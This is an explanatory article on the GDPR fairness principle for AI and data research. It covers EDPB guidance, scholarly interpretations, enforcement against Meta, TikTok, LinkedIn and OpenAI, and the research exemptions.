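# The GDPR fairness principle in AI and data research: unjustified detriment, discrimination and exploitation

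## What does the GDPR mean by processing data fairly?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 5 sets out the principles that govern every use of such data. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), requires organisations to process them "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The duty to process data fairly is known as the fairness principle, which the regulation does not define. The most detailed official interpretation comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the member states' data protection regulators. In its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), the EDPB interpreted fairness as prohibiting processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person the data are about.

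Machine-learning researchers use "fairness" more narrowly, for statistical measures of whether a model treats groups alike, and this sense only partly overlaps with the GDPR's. A diagnostic model with the same error rate for men and women may pass a statistical test of fairness, but the hospital that trained it on patients' scans may still have breached the GDPR if it told those patients it would use the scans only to treat them.

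### Who owes the duty, and when

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Examples include a name, a photograph, a voice recording, or a forum post under a traceable pseudonym. The controller decides why and how to process the data. In research, this is usually the university or company rather than the individual scientist. A processor, such as a cloud host or a labelling firm, handles data on the controller's instructions, and the controller is also responsible for building data protection into that work. The supervisory authority is the national regulator that enforces the GDPR.

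The GDPR requires fairness in addition to other conditions. A controller needs a legal basis listed in Article 6, for example consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the data subjects. Stricter rules in Article 9 cover special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR.

"Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collection and storage to disclosure and erasure, so machine-learning research falls under the principle at almost every stage:

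- Collection: a team downloads web pages, records volunteers or obtains hospital files.
- Labelling: annotators look at the material and attach judgements to it. A tag such as "angry" on a recognisable face is new personal data, and the annotators are data subjects themselves if the project logs their work.
- Training: software computes over the records many times, and the finished model may be able to reproduce some of them.
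- Evaluation: the team runs the model on test sets, which often describe real people too.
- Publication: the team releases a dataset or model to recipients it does not know.
- Reuse: another team takes the dataset for a purpose of its own and becomes a controller in its turn.

The EDPB stated that even when someone has knowingly allowed their data to be published, other controllers may not freely process that data and need their own legal basis.

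### The legal texts behind the word

Article 8(2) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties, also requires that personal data "be processed fairly for specified purposes" and on a legitimate basis laid down by law. Amending the GDPR therefore could not abolish the fairness requirement. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, would leave the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged.

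Two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, suggest what the legislators meant by fairness. Recital 39 links fairness with openness. People should know that an organisation is collecting or using their data, for what purposes, and what risks and rights this involves. Recital 71 concerns profiling and automated decisions. It calls on the controller to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, to correct the causes of inaccuracy, and to prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, health or sexual orientation. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties by themselves. But recital 71 helps to define fairness because it connects the term with the results of processing, and disclosing a discriminatory result in a privacy notice does not make it fair.

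### What the EDPB changed between 2019 and 2020

The EDPB's definition of fairness covers both openness and results, and it took its present form through a public consultation. The first version of *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) dates from 13 November 2019. The EDPB accepted comments until 16 January 2020 and adopted the final text on 20 October 2020. It still publishes both versions.

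The 2019 draft used "shall not" to bar any processing that was "detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the data subject. The final text changed "shall not" to "should not", "detrimental" to "unjustifiably detrimental" and "discriminatory" to "unlawfully discriminatory", and the EDPB gave no reasons in it for the change. Read literally, the draft made it unfair for a tax office to use bank records to find an evader, or for a university to use exam logs to catch a cheat, because both leave the person worse off. With "unjustifiably" added, processing can harm someone and still be fair. The question is then whether the harm is justified, given what the processing is for, whether it is necessary and what safeguards surround it.

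The word "unlawfully" allows for the fact that treating people differently is not wrong in itself. An unsigned *Response to Consultation* on the draft had asked whether a bank that does not want to lend large sums to people on low incomes is discriminating. Under the final wording, the answer depends on anti-discrimination law. This makes the standard firmer but narrower, because much of that law protects only listed characteristics in listed fields, such as employment. A model that works badly for people on low incomes may not discriminate unlawfully, in which case someone who objects to it would have to argue unjustified detriment instead.

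The other two limbs, "unexpected" and "misleading", received no qualifier in the definition.

PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions*, guidance for researchers from an EU-funded project, still contains the older 2019 definition. A team that works from it would hold itself to a stricter test than the one the EDPB finally adopted.

### The fourteen design elements

After the definition, the EDPB listed elements that controllers may build into their processing to make it fair. The draft had twelve and the final text has fourteen. The table groups the EDPB's single list by the part of the definition each element mainly serves, though autonomy and interaction fit their groups only loosely.

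| Limb | Element | What the EDPB asks of controllers | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detriment | Non-exploitation | Do not exploit data subjects' needs or vulnerabilities | "Shall not" became "should not" |
| Detriment | Power balance | Aim for a balanced relationship; where that is impossible, recognise the imbalance and counter it | Draft: avoid or mitigate imbalances "when possible" |
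| Detriment | No risk transfer | Do not shift the risks of the enterprise onto data subjects | Formerly a sentence under power balance |
| Detriment | Consumer choice | Do not lock users in unfairly, for instance by impairing their right to take their data elsewhere | "In an unfair manner" is new; personalised services are no longer an example |
| Detriment | Respect rights | Respect fundamental rights and do not impinge on them without express justification in law | The exception is new |
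| Detriment | Ethical | Consider the wider impact on people's rights and dignity | None |
| Discrimination | Non-discrimination | Do not unfairly discriminate against data subjects | "Unfairly" is new |
| Discrimination | Human intervention | Involve qualified people who can uncover machine bias, in line with the right concerning automated decisions in Article 22 | Minor rewording |
| Discrimination | Fair algorithms | Regularly check algorithms against their purposes, adjust them to reduce bias, and inform people about predictions concerning them | Draft: information only |
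| Unexpected | Expectation | Keep to data subjects' reasonable expectations | "Reasonable" is new |
| Unexpected | Autonomy | Give people as much say as possible over the use of their data and its conditions | "Shall" became "should" |
| Unexpected | Interaction | Let people communicate with the controller and exercise their rights | Minor rewording |
| Misleading | No deception | Present information and options neutrally, without deceptive or manipulative language or design | New |
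| Misleading | Truthful | Make information about the processing available, act as declared and do not mislead | Duty to "provide account" replaced by a duty to make information available |

Several of these changes match requests from the consultation. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the words "reasonable expectations" and "unfairly discriminate" in its *Response to EDPB consultation on Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), and both are in the final list. Adding "reasonable" changes the test from what people actually expected to what they could sensibly have expected. "Unfairly" is odder, because it appears in an explanation of fairness and does not match "unlawfully" in the definition a few lines above. Discrimination that is unfair but lawful would fail the list's test but pass the definition's, at least on the discrimination limb.

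Industry also objected to the suggestion that a personalised service locks people in. Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry association, argued that this went well beyond the GDPR, and DIGITALEUROPE thought the right to data portability in Article 20 was the proper remedy for lock-in. The EDPB dropped the reference to personalisation and tied the lock-in element to Article 20, but kept it under fairness.

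Not every change to the guidelines favoured business. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 4/2019*, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) of the University of Nottingham asked for the sections on transparency and lawfulness to include a rule against deceptive or manipulative language and design. Their wording appears almost unchanged in the final text, as the "no deception" element of fairness. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move the item on algorithms to the transparency section because it then dealt only with information. The EDPB instead added regular checks and the correction of bias, so the item covers much more than transparency. CIPL, a think tank financed by a law firm and 89 member companies, argued in *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2020) that the GDPR requires human intervention only for certain automated decisions, and that software for assessing algorithms can also serve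 fairness. The EDPB kept the human element and tied it more closely to Article 22.

The list comes with two examples. In the first, a search engine operator wants users to agree to wider data collection for advertising. It must make consent and refusal equally visible and describe accurately what follows from each. In the second, a streaming service may give premium subscribers faster customer service, provided that ordinary subscribers who ask for their data still get an answer without undue delay and within a month at the latest. Neither example concerns research, but the search engine case applies easily to a platform that asks its users to let it train a model on their posts.

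### How much weight the guidelines carry

Article 5 of the GDPR makes fair processing a legal duty, but the four-limb definition and the fourteen elements come from guidelines that the EDPB issued under Article 70. Nothing in the regulation obliges controllers or courts to follow those guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what Article 5 means.

The draft did not clearly separate recommendations from binding rules. Bitkom complained that "shall", in a list of best practices, reads like a legal requirement. In *Opinion on the draft Guidelines 4/2019 of the European Data Protection Board*, Zsolt Bártfai called the text just one possible interpretation of Article 25, which courts might not confirm, and asked the EDPB to distinguish its recommendations from binding rules. The EDPB replaced a number of "shalls" with "shoulds" and added that the elements and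 examples are "neither exhaustive nor binding".

A controller may therefore leave out any of the EDPB's fourteen elements that does not suit its project, but it can also meet all fourteen and still be acting unfairly. Although the list is not binding, a research team should not ignore it. The regulators who investigate complaints also sit on the EDPB, so a team that departs from their published reading should expect to explain why.

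### From principle to design duty

Article 5 sets out the principles that processing must follow, including fairness. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires the controller to adopt technical and organisational measures that put those principles into effect, both when it decides how to process the data and during the processing itself. In choosing these measures, the controller takes account of the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risks to people's rights. A machine-learning team should therefore consider fairness when it picks its sources, writes its labelling instructions and chooses a release format. If it waits until after release, it may have breached Article 25 even if no one has yet been harmed.

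The EDPB does not prescribe particular measures, but the ones a controller chooses must be effective. Controllers may consider cost when choosing between measures, but cost does not justify having none. The draft was stricter and included a statement that inability to pay was no excuse, which the EDPB removed after Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE objected. Bitkom also feared that controllers would have to carry out an assessment for every processing operation, similar to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The EDPB still requires controllers to assess risks case by case, and they may need a DPIA as well.

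The EDPB's fullest example for AI, in its chapter on accuracy, is an insurance company that wants a model to help it price risk. To avoid bias, the company takes training data from a pool of customers that is representative of the population. It pseudonymises the records before moving them to the training system, so nobody can attribute them to a person without separately kept information. It tests for discriminatory results during development and again before release, and keeps reviewing the output afterwards. In the draft, the company was a bank that should "never rely solely on the AI" to grant loans, according to DIGITALEUROPE's quotation of the passage. The final version allows fully automated decisions within the exceptions in Article 22.

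Article 25(2) requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The EDPB takes this to mean that data subjects should have a chance to intervene before their data are published on the open internet, especially where children or vulnerable groups are concerned. This clearly covers the release of a public dataset of identifiable people.

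Article 5(2), the accountability principle, makes the controller responsible for complying with the principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice confirmed that the controller bears the burden of proving that processing is fair. The EDPB suggests using performance indicators as evidence, such as false positive and false negative rates or a fall in complaints, or giving a reasoned account of why the chosen measures are effective. A research team that processes data fairly but keeps no record of how it did so is therefore in a weak position.

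If a supervisory authority is not satisfied by the evidence, it can issue a warning or reprimand, restrict or ban the processing, or impose a fine. The maximum fine for breaching the Article 5 principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching Article 25 is half that.

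## Is fairness a rule of its own, and is it enforced?

The EDPB treats fairness as a separate rule, so a controller can break it even after meeting the GDPR's information requirements. In 2022 and 2023, the EDPB issued binding decisions that required Ireland's regulator to find that Meta and TikTok had breached the fairness principle. Several scholars read the GDPR the same way, though they disagree about what the rule contains. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the EDPB's reading. Enforcement has also been milder than the findings suggest, as in the Facebook case, where the Irish regulator refused to impose an extra fine for unfairness.

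### What scholars take fairness to require

On the narrowest reading, fairness is little more than transparency. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, attribute this view to Sarah Eskens and to Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who pointed out that the GDPR mentions fairness only alongside lawfulness or transparency. If they are right, a university that has a legal basis and tells people clearly what it will do with their data has met the fairness requirement.

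The wording of the GDPR does not fit this reading well. In its decision on Instagram, the EDPB (2023) listed places where the regulation pairs "fair" with "lawful", such as recital 39, and others where it pairs "fair" with "transparent", such as recital 60 and Article 13. Because the word appears alongside both, it is unlikely to be a synonym for either. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, required fair and lawful processing but had no separate principle of transparency, so informing people was part of treating them fairly. In *Bara* (2015), decided under that directive, the Court of Justice held that fairness obliged a public body to tell people it was passing their data to another one. The GDPR then made transparency a principle in its own right. Unless fairness lost its content at that point, it must cover more than informing people.

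Häuselmann and Custers base their argument on outcomes, citing food deliveries that cost up to 50% more in wealthy neighbourhoods and an allegation that Uber charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Customers would object to either practice even if the company fully disclosed it. But the examples show only what people consider unfair, and Häuselmann and Custers accept that the GDPR usually allows such pricing if the company follows the procedural rules.

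Clifford and Ausloos (2018), in *Data protection and the role of fairness*, argued that fairness is distinct from the other principles and overarches them. Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, explain that it has two parts. The procedural part requires the controller to bear in mind people's interests and capacities when it informs them. The second part, "fair balancing", requires the controller to weigh people's rights and interests against its own. Both apply before processing starts, for example when the controller chooses a legal basis, and during processing, when people ask to see or erase their data.

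Suppose a team wants to record people with early dementia at home to train a speech model. The procedural part of fairness requires the team to give them an explanation they can follow. The balancing part raises the further question of whether all-day recording is proportionate to the aim, even for someone who has understood the explanation.

On this view, the legislators have already done much of the balancing. Kasirzadeh and Clifford accept that a controller mostly achieves a fair balance by applying the GDPR's specific rules, but add that someone still has to interpret those rules in light of fairness. Regulators gave little help with this. In 2021, the two reviewed official guidance on DPIAs and found that it rarely mentioned the fairness principle.

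In a 2020 paper, Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University argued that fairness depends on whether the controller has substantially reduced the imbalances that leave people vulnerable, and that following formal procedures is not enough. For example, an employer that wants to train a model on its call-centre staff's recorded calls might have a privacy notice, a consent form and a complaints procedure, but the staff might still be afraid to refuse. On Malgieri's reading, the employer would have to address that fear, for instance by having an outside body collect the consents so that managers never learn who refused.

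Malgieri bases part of his case on translation. The GDPR has equal force in all the EU's official languages, and several versions don't use a close equivalent of "fair". The French and Spanish texts require processing to be *loyale* and *leal*, meaning loyal. The German text uses *Treu und Glauben*, the term for good faith in German contract law. The Italian GDPR uses *corretto* (correct), while the Italian version of the Charter uses *lealtà* (loyalty). Words like these describe how one party should treat another who has to trust it. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that fairness is only a duty to disclose, and they have little to do with a model's error rates. They support Malgieri's view of the relationship between the parties more than his view of effects, since a controller can act loyally and still do harm.

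Malgieri (2025), in *Scalable Fairness*, later proposed a five-level scale on which fairness duties grow with the power one party has over the other. Strangers on a pavement owe each other only a duty to do no harm, professionals owe more to their clients, and dominant platforms owe more still. He presents the scale as a way to order and interpret existing law. It remains a scholar's proposal, although the GDPR does something similar by requiring a data protection impact assessment where risks are high.

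Häuselmann and Custers tried to make the principle concrete by borrowing from other fields of EU law. They arrived at seven elements.

| Element | Borrowed from | Concerns | What the controller should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Consumer law | The parties | Whether its balancing of interests violates good faith |
| No abuse of power | Competition law | The parties | Whether it is abusing a dominant position or unequal power |
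| Vulnerability | Consumer, competition and data protection law | The parties | Whether the person is vulnerable, and whether it has taken this into account |
| No detrimental effects | Consumer law | The outcome | Whether harm is likely, and how it has dealt with that |
| Autonomy | Consumer law | The outcome | Whether it misleads or pressures people, or narrows their freedom to decide |
| Non-discrimination | Non-discrimination, competition and data protection law | The outcome | Whether the result is likely to be discriminatory |
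| Accuracy | Data protection law | The outcome | How inaccurate the data are, and the conclusions it draws from them |

Most of these overlap with the EDPB's fourteen design elements, but accuracy is an addition. It matters for machine learning because some predictions, such as a label of "high credit risk", cannot be verified, yet a lender may treat that label as a fact. Borrowing from competition law also has limits. In competition law an authority must first establish that a company dominates a particular market, whereas almost every controller has more power over personal data than the people the data describe.

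Häuselmann and Custers want the seven elements to serve as red lines, so that a controller that ignored them would breach Article 5(1)(a). They concede that ignoring them is not currently a breach, except for discrimination, which recital 71 mentions explicitly. That concedes too much, because by the time they wrote, the EDPB had already counted a lack of autonomy and an imbalance of power towards a breach by Meta.

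### The Meta decisions

When a company operates across the EU, the supervisory authority in the country of its main establishment leads the investigation. For Meta and TikTok this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If it does not accept their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a decision under Article 65 of the GDPR. Unlike the EDPB's guidelines, this decision is binding on the lead authority.

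The EDPB's Binding Decisions 3/2022 on Facebook and 4/2022 on Instagram, both dated 5 December 2022, arose from complaints about the terms that the two services asked users to accept when the GDPR took effect. On Instagram, users clicked a button marked "Agree to Terms". The complainant believed that Meta was forcing people to consent to the use of their data for personalised advertising. Meta argued that it did not need consent because it had to process the data to perform its contract with users, a separate legal basis under Article 6(1)(b).

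In its draft decisions, the DPC found that Meta had breached the duty of transparency by not making clear what processing it carried out on which legal basis. It declined to examine fairness, which it considered outside the complaint. The Italian authority objected, arguing that transparency is about how clearly the terms and privacy policy inform users, while fairness is about how the company dealt with the lawfulness of its processing. The authority accused Meta of misrepresenting its legal basis and of stretching the idea of a contract to cover a massive collection of data for many purposes.

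The EDPB agreed with the Italian authority. It noted that the Instagram complaint had called Meta's conduct unfair, and reasoned that a controller can breach the principles in Article 5 directly, since Article 83(5)(a) allows fines for such breaches. It treated fairness, lawfulness and transparency as linked but distinct. Because fairness has "an independent meaning", it must still be assessed after a finding on transparency.

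The EDPB applied several elements from its 2020 guidelines to decide whether Meta had been unfair. The "Agree to Terms" button had confused users about whether they were consenting, contrary to their reasonable expectations. The service's presentation was misleading. Users could not tell which data Meta processed for what purpose, so they could hardly exercise their rights. They also faced a "take it or leave it" choice, with no comparable service to move to and no way to opt out of a particular use of their data. The EDPB ordered the DPC to add a finding of unfairness.

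The DPC's Instagram decision (2023) accordingly includes a separate finding of unfairness. The EDPB's *Ireland* (2023) gives the fines as €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. For Facebook, the EDPB had told the DPC to take the unfairness into account when setting the other fines, and had left it to decide whether a further fine was appropriate. In its final Facebook decision (2023), the DPC decided against one. It argued that the fairness finding rested largely on the same lack of transparency for which it was already fining the company, and that a second fine would risk punishing Facebook twice for one wrong.

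The DPC's argument had some merit, because a clear notice would have fixed most of what the EDPB called unfair, including the confusion about the button and the legal basis. A notice would not have given users an alternative service or a way to refuse advertising, but the EDPB cited this imbalance as further support for a conclusion it had already reached. The Meta decisions establish that a breach of the fairness principle can be a separate infringement, but they include no example of a controller that had a valid legal basis, informed people properly and was still unfair.

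The EDPB also gave the elements of fairness in its guidelines more weight than their non-binding status would suggest. In the Facebook decision, it called autonomy, reasonable expectations, power balance, the avoidance of deception, and ethical and truthful processing "key requirements" of the principle, and it counted Meta's failure to meet them as part of the breach. If someone complains that a research project is unfair, a regulator is therefore likely to consult this list first.

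### The TikTok decision

Binding Decision 2/2023, of 2 August 2023, which relied less on poor information, concerned two pop-up notices that TikTok showed to users aged 13 to 17 between 31 July and 31 December 2020. The EDPB (2023) described both when it announced the outcome. The first appeared at registration and nudged children towards a public account with a button marked "Skip". The second appeared when they posted a video, with "Post Now" in bold, darker text and "cancel" on a lighter button. A child who wanted to keep the video private had to press "cancel" and then look for the privacy settings.

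The EDPB found that TikTok had infringed the fairness principle because neither notice presented the options in an objective and neutral way, and the more private choice was harder to reach. It told the DPC to record the infringement and to order TikTok to remove such designs. The DPC's draft had not included the finding, which came from an objection by Berlin's data protection authority, according to the National Law Review. The DPC fined TikTok €345 million, but for its other infringements, which included making children's accounts public by default.

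Here fairness applied to design choices that the rules on information do not easily cover. TikTok could have described both options accurately and still steered children towards one of them through colour, position and the number of clicks. The same reasoning would apply to a recording app that shows a bold "Share my voice for research" above a faint "Not now" and hides the option to refuse in a settings menu.

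The DPC has since made a finding of this kind without an instruction from the EDPB. In October 2024 it found that LinkedIn had breached the fairness principle, as well as the rules on legal basis and information, when it processed members' data for targeted advertising. The fines totalled €310 million.

### What the EU courts have said

Meta and TikTok both asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's binding decisions against them. For some years it was unclear whether companies could bring such cases, because a national authority issues the final decision addressed to the company. In February 2026 the Court of Justice held that WhatsApp could challenge an earlier binding decision directly, and sent its case back to the General Court. The ruling made it easier for companies to challenge the EDPB's reasoning in the EU courts.

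Other litigation over the Meta decisions did not depend on the meaning of fairness. The DPC sued the EDPB for instructing it to investigate further, and lost in the General Court in January 2025. A complainant also took the EDPB to court over its procedure. According to an extract from the General Court's judgment, available on the legal database Lexploria, noyb, the privacy organisation that backed the complaint, wrote to the EDPB in August 2022 to demand that it respect the complainant's right to be heard.

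The Court of Justice has said little about what "fairly" means in Article 5 of the GDPR. In 2021, Kasirzadeh and Clifford described the fairness principle as undefined in both legislation and case law. Häuselmann and Custers find some support for a broader reading in the Court's frequent references to a "fair balance" between competing rights. In *Google Spain* (2014), for instance, the Court held that the balance may depend on the nature of the information and how sensitive it is for the person's private life. But the Court uses "fair balance" whenever fundamental rights conflict, including in copyright disputes, so the phrase is weak evidence for a broader reading of Article 5.

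In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company's dominant position matters when deciding whether users consented freely. Unequal power is therefore relevant under the GDPR's definition of consent, but the judgment leaves open whether the fairness principle would have led to the same result. The Court also held that the controller must prove that its processing is fair.

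### Is the principle too vague to support a fine?

Lawyers for companies have complained that controllers cannot know in advance what fairness requires, as Paul Maynard and Madelaine Harrington of the law firm Covington do in *It's just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle*. The GDPR sets out concrete requirements for lawfulness in Article 6 and for transparency in Articles 12 to 14, but it contains very little on when processing is fair. The complaint has a basis in European human rights law, which requires that people be able to foresee, if necessary with a lawyer's help, which conduct may be punished. GDPR fines can be large enough for companies to argue that this protection applies to them.

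The usual reply is that open standards are common in law and become clearer as authorities and courts apply them. Häuselmann and Custers call principles "open norms" that let judges adapt the law to new circumstances. Under the EU's Unfair Terms Directive, for example, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Competition law is a better comparison for fines. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant companies from imposing "unfair" prices or trading conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

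Those standards are now workable because courts have applied them for decades, and because the directive on unfair commercial practices includes a blacklist of conduct that is always unfair. The GDPR's fairness principle has a few regulators' decisions and no blacklist. The comparison shows that a legislator may attach heavy fines to a vague word, but it does less to help a controller that has to decide today whether a new kind of dataset is fair.

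In the Facebook case, Meta argued that the DPC was imposing a new and subjective interpretation of the GDPR. Meta made this argument about transparency, but a company accused of unfairness could make it too. The DPC answered that published guidelines had set out the level of compliance it expected.

The dates weaken that answer for fairness. TikTok's pop-ups were in use from 31 July 2020, but the element on deceptive design appeared only in the final guidelines that October. The guidance that best matched the case was therefore not yet final for more than half of the period in question. However, the 2019 draft already described misleading processing as unfair, and a company can realise without an official list that it should not steer children towards public settings.

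The Court of Justice also ruled, in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. Authorities could therefore still fine conduct that resembles something regulators have already condemned. A fine for unfairness alone would be hard to defend if a research team was the first to face a question and had carefully documented its reasoning.

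### What follows from a breach

The DPC took the higher maximum fine that Article 83(5) sets for breaches of the Article 5 principles as a sign that the legislators considered them particularly significant. The maximum rarely determines the actual fine, because the authority must weigh eleven criteria, including the seriousness and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected and what the controller did to limit the damage. If one set of processing operations breaks several rules, Article 83(3) caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious infringement. Member states may also decide whether authorities can fine public bodies at all, so a public university may face no fine in one country and a substantial one in another.

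Under Article 58(2), an authority can also order a controller to change its processing or erase data, which can be a heavier burden than a fine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) gave Meta three months to rewrite Facebook's terms and privacy policy and to stop relying on the contract as its legal basis for behavioural advertising. Meta argued that it needed more time and that having to start at once would harm its right to appeal. The DPC rejected both arguments, citing the company's resources. A comparable order might require a research group to withdraw a published dataset, or to remove certain people's records and retrain its model.

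People who have suffered harm can claim compensation in court under Article 82, whether or not a regulator has acted. In *Österreichische Post* (2023) the Court of Justice held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must show damage and a causal link, though the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this generously in November 2024, in a case about data that third parties had scraped from Facebook. It accepted that losing control of one's data can be damage in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. Awards of that size could add up to a large liability for someone who has scraped data about a million people, if enough of them sue.

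### When a model's training was unlawful

The DPC asked the EDPB whether a fault in a model's training affects everyone who uses the model later. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the EDPB distinguished three scenarios. The answer depends mainly on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it.

If a company trains a model on personal data without a legal basis, the model retains some of those data, and the company then runs a chatbot on it, the EDPB does not treat the chatbot as automatically unlawful. It says authorities should examine case by case whether development and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the missing legal basis affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interests for the chatbot, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test, because it may increase the risks to people or mean they would not expect the later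 use.

In the second scenario, another organisation, such as a hospital, obtains the model from the developer and deploys it. The hospital is responsible for its own processing, and the EDPB expects it to check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks of the deployment. The hospital should check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found an infringement. If one has, the hospital cannot plausibly claim that it did not know.

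Finally, the developer may make the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. Under the EDPB's demanding test, the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals from the model, or of obtaining such data through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model passes, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and the earlier breach does not affect its later use. A deployer still needs a legal basis for any new personal data it collects, such as users' questions.

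Even if the model is anonymised, an authority can still fine the developer for unlawful training or order it to delete the unlawful dataset. The EDPB also mentions deleting the model itself as a possible measure, subject to proportionality. Later users could then lose the model even if their own processing is lawful.

The three scenarios concern training without a legal basis, so they do not settle what happens when a developer had a legal basis but treated people unfairly. The EDPB's reasoning could extend to that case, because a deployer's duty to account for its own processing covers fairness as well as lawfulness. This is an inference that no binding decision yet supports.

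In an early test of how regulators punish unlawful training, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI on 20 December 2024, three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not met its duty to inform people, had failed to notify the authority of a data breach in March 2023, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, and press reports a year later said that the court had annulled it. Even the original decision offered little guidance on fairness as a separate ground, because the Garante based its findings on legal basis, information, security and age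 checks.

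## Does fairness ask less of scientific research?

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research, including those on reusing personal data, keeping it and erasing it on request. It does not relax the fairness principle. A research purpose can help justify a burden on the people concerned, so it may change the result of a fairness assessment, but researchers must meet the same standard as everyone else. In practice, the dispute is mostly about which work counts as research, since a company that trains a commercial model would also benefit from the lighter rules.

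### What the GDPR relaxes

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) give the fullest official account of the research rules. The EDPB adopted them on 15 April 2026 as a version for public consultation, so their interpretations are provisional as well as non-binding. The relaxations in the table come from the GDPR itself, except for the last row, which is the EDPB's reading of the balancing test for legitimate interest.

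| Rule | What changes for research | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Reusing data for research counts as compatible with the purpose of collection | The controller still needs a legal basis |
| Storage, Article 5(1)(e) | The controller may keep identifiable data after the original purpose has ended | It must name a project or area of research, not research in general |
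| Information, Article 14(5)(b) | The controller need not inform people individually if this is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research | Covers only data obtained from someone other than the data subject |
| Erasure, Article 17(3)(d) | The controller may refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it | It must assess each request |
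| Objection, Article 21(6) | The controller may refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest | It should consider the person's particular situation |
| Access, correction, restriction and objection, Article 89(2) | EU or national law may limit these rights | Only where the rights would seriously impair the research |
| Balancing test, Article 6(1)(f) | Research often carries significant weight | Remaining risks to people can still outweigh it |

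A controller that reuses customer or patient data for research does not have to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but a controller that collected data for research and then wants to use them in a product does. The EDPB gives the example of an institute that gathers public social media posts to study a written dialect, and later reuses them to build a spelling app for a second study of how people's writing improves. The institute can skip the compatibility test because the app also serves research, but it still has to check that it has a legal basis for the reuse. It would need to carry out the test if it decided to sell the app.

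The research exception to the right to erasure is harder to rely on when a project uses data from a large number of people, because the EDPB doubts that deleting the records of those who ask would seriously impair such a project. A clinical team with forty patients has a better case for refusing. The exception is therefore least useful to developers of very large training datasets, who are also likely to find individual deletion most inconvenient.

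Private companies can refuse objections too, if their legitimate interest coincides with a public interest and they strictly need the data. They should still consider who is objecting, because someone with a rare disease may be recognisable even after the researchers have replaced names with codes, and a researcher may recognise a relative.

The exception to the duty to inform people is also narrow. The EDPB accepts that individual notices may take disproportionate effort when a dataset covers very many people and their contact details are out of date, or when the data are more than about ten years old. It also accepts some covert research, such as a study of reports of suspected child abuse in which researchers do not tell the alleged abusers, who would inevitably object. In such cases, it expects researchers to publish general information instead, or to inform people once this can no longer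 damage the study. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a similar exception for data that researchers collect directly from participants.

The rules also vary by country. Denmark, Finland and Italy, for example, have used Article 89(2) to limit some rights in research. The EDPB's draft lists Article 19, the duty to tell recipients about corrections and deletions, among the rights that such laws may limit. The regulation allows that only for archiving in the public interest, so a research team should not rely on this part of the draft.

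### Why none of this displaces fairness

When the EDPB lists the GDPR's research provisions, it cites only the parts of Article 5 on purpose limitation and storage limitation, not Article 5(1)(a) on fairness. Article 89(2) allows laws to limit certain rights of data subjects but does not mention the Article 5 principles.

Two other articles come closer to an exemption. Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict parts of Article 5 to protect important public interests, but only so far as those parts correspond to the rights and duties in Articles 12 to 22. Article 85 requires member states to exempt "academic expression" from the GDPR's principles where this is necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. A historian who names people in a book may benefit from such an exemption, but training a model is much harder to describe as academic expression. A researcher can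 rely on either article only if a legislator has acted on it, and any such law must respect the Charter, which requires fair processing.

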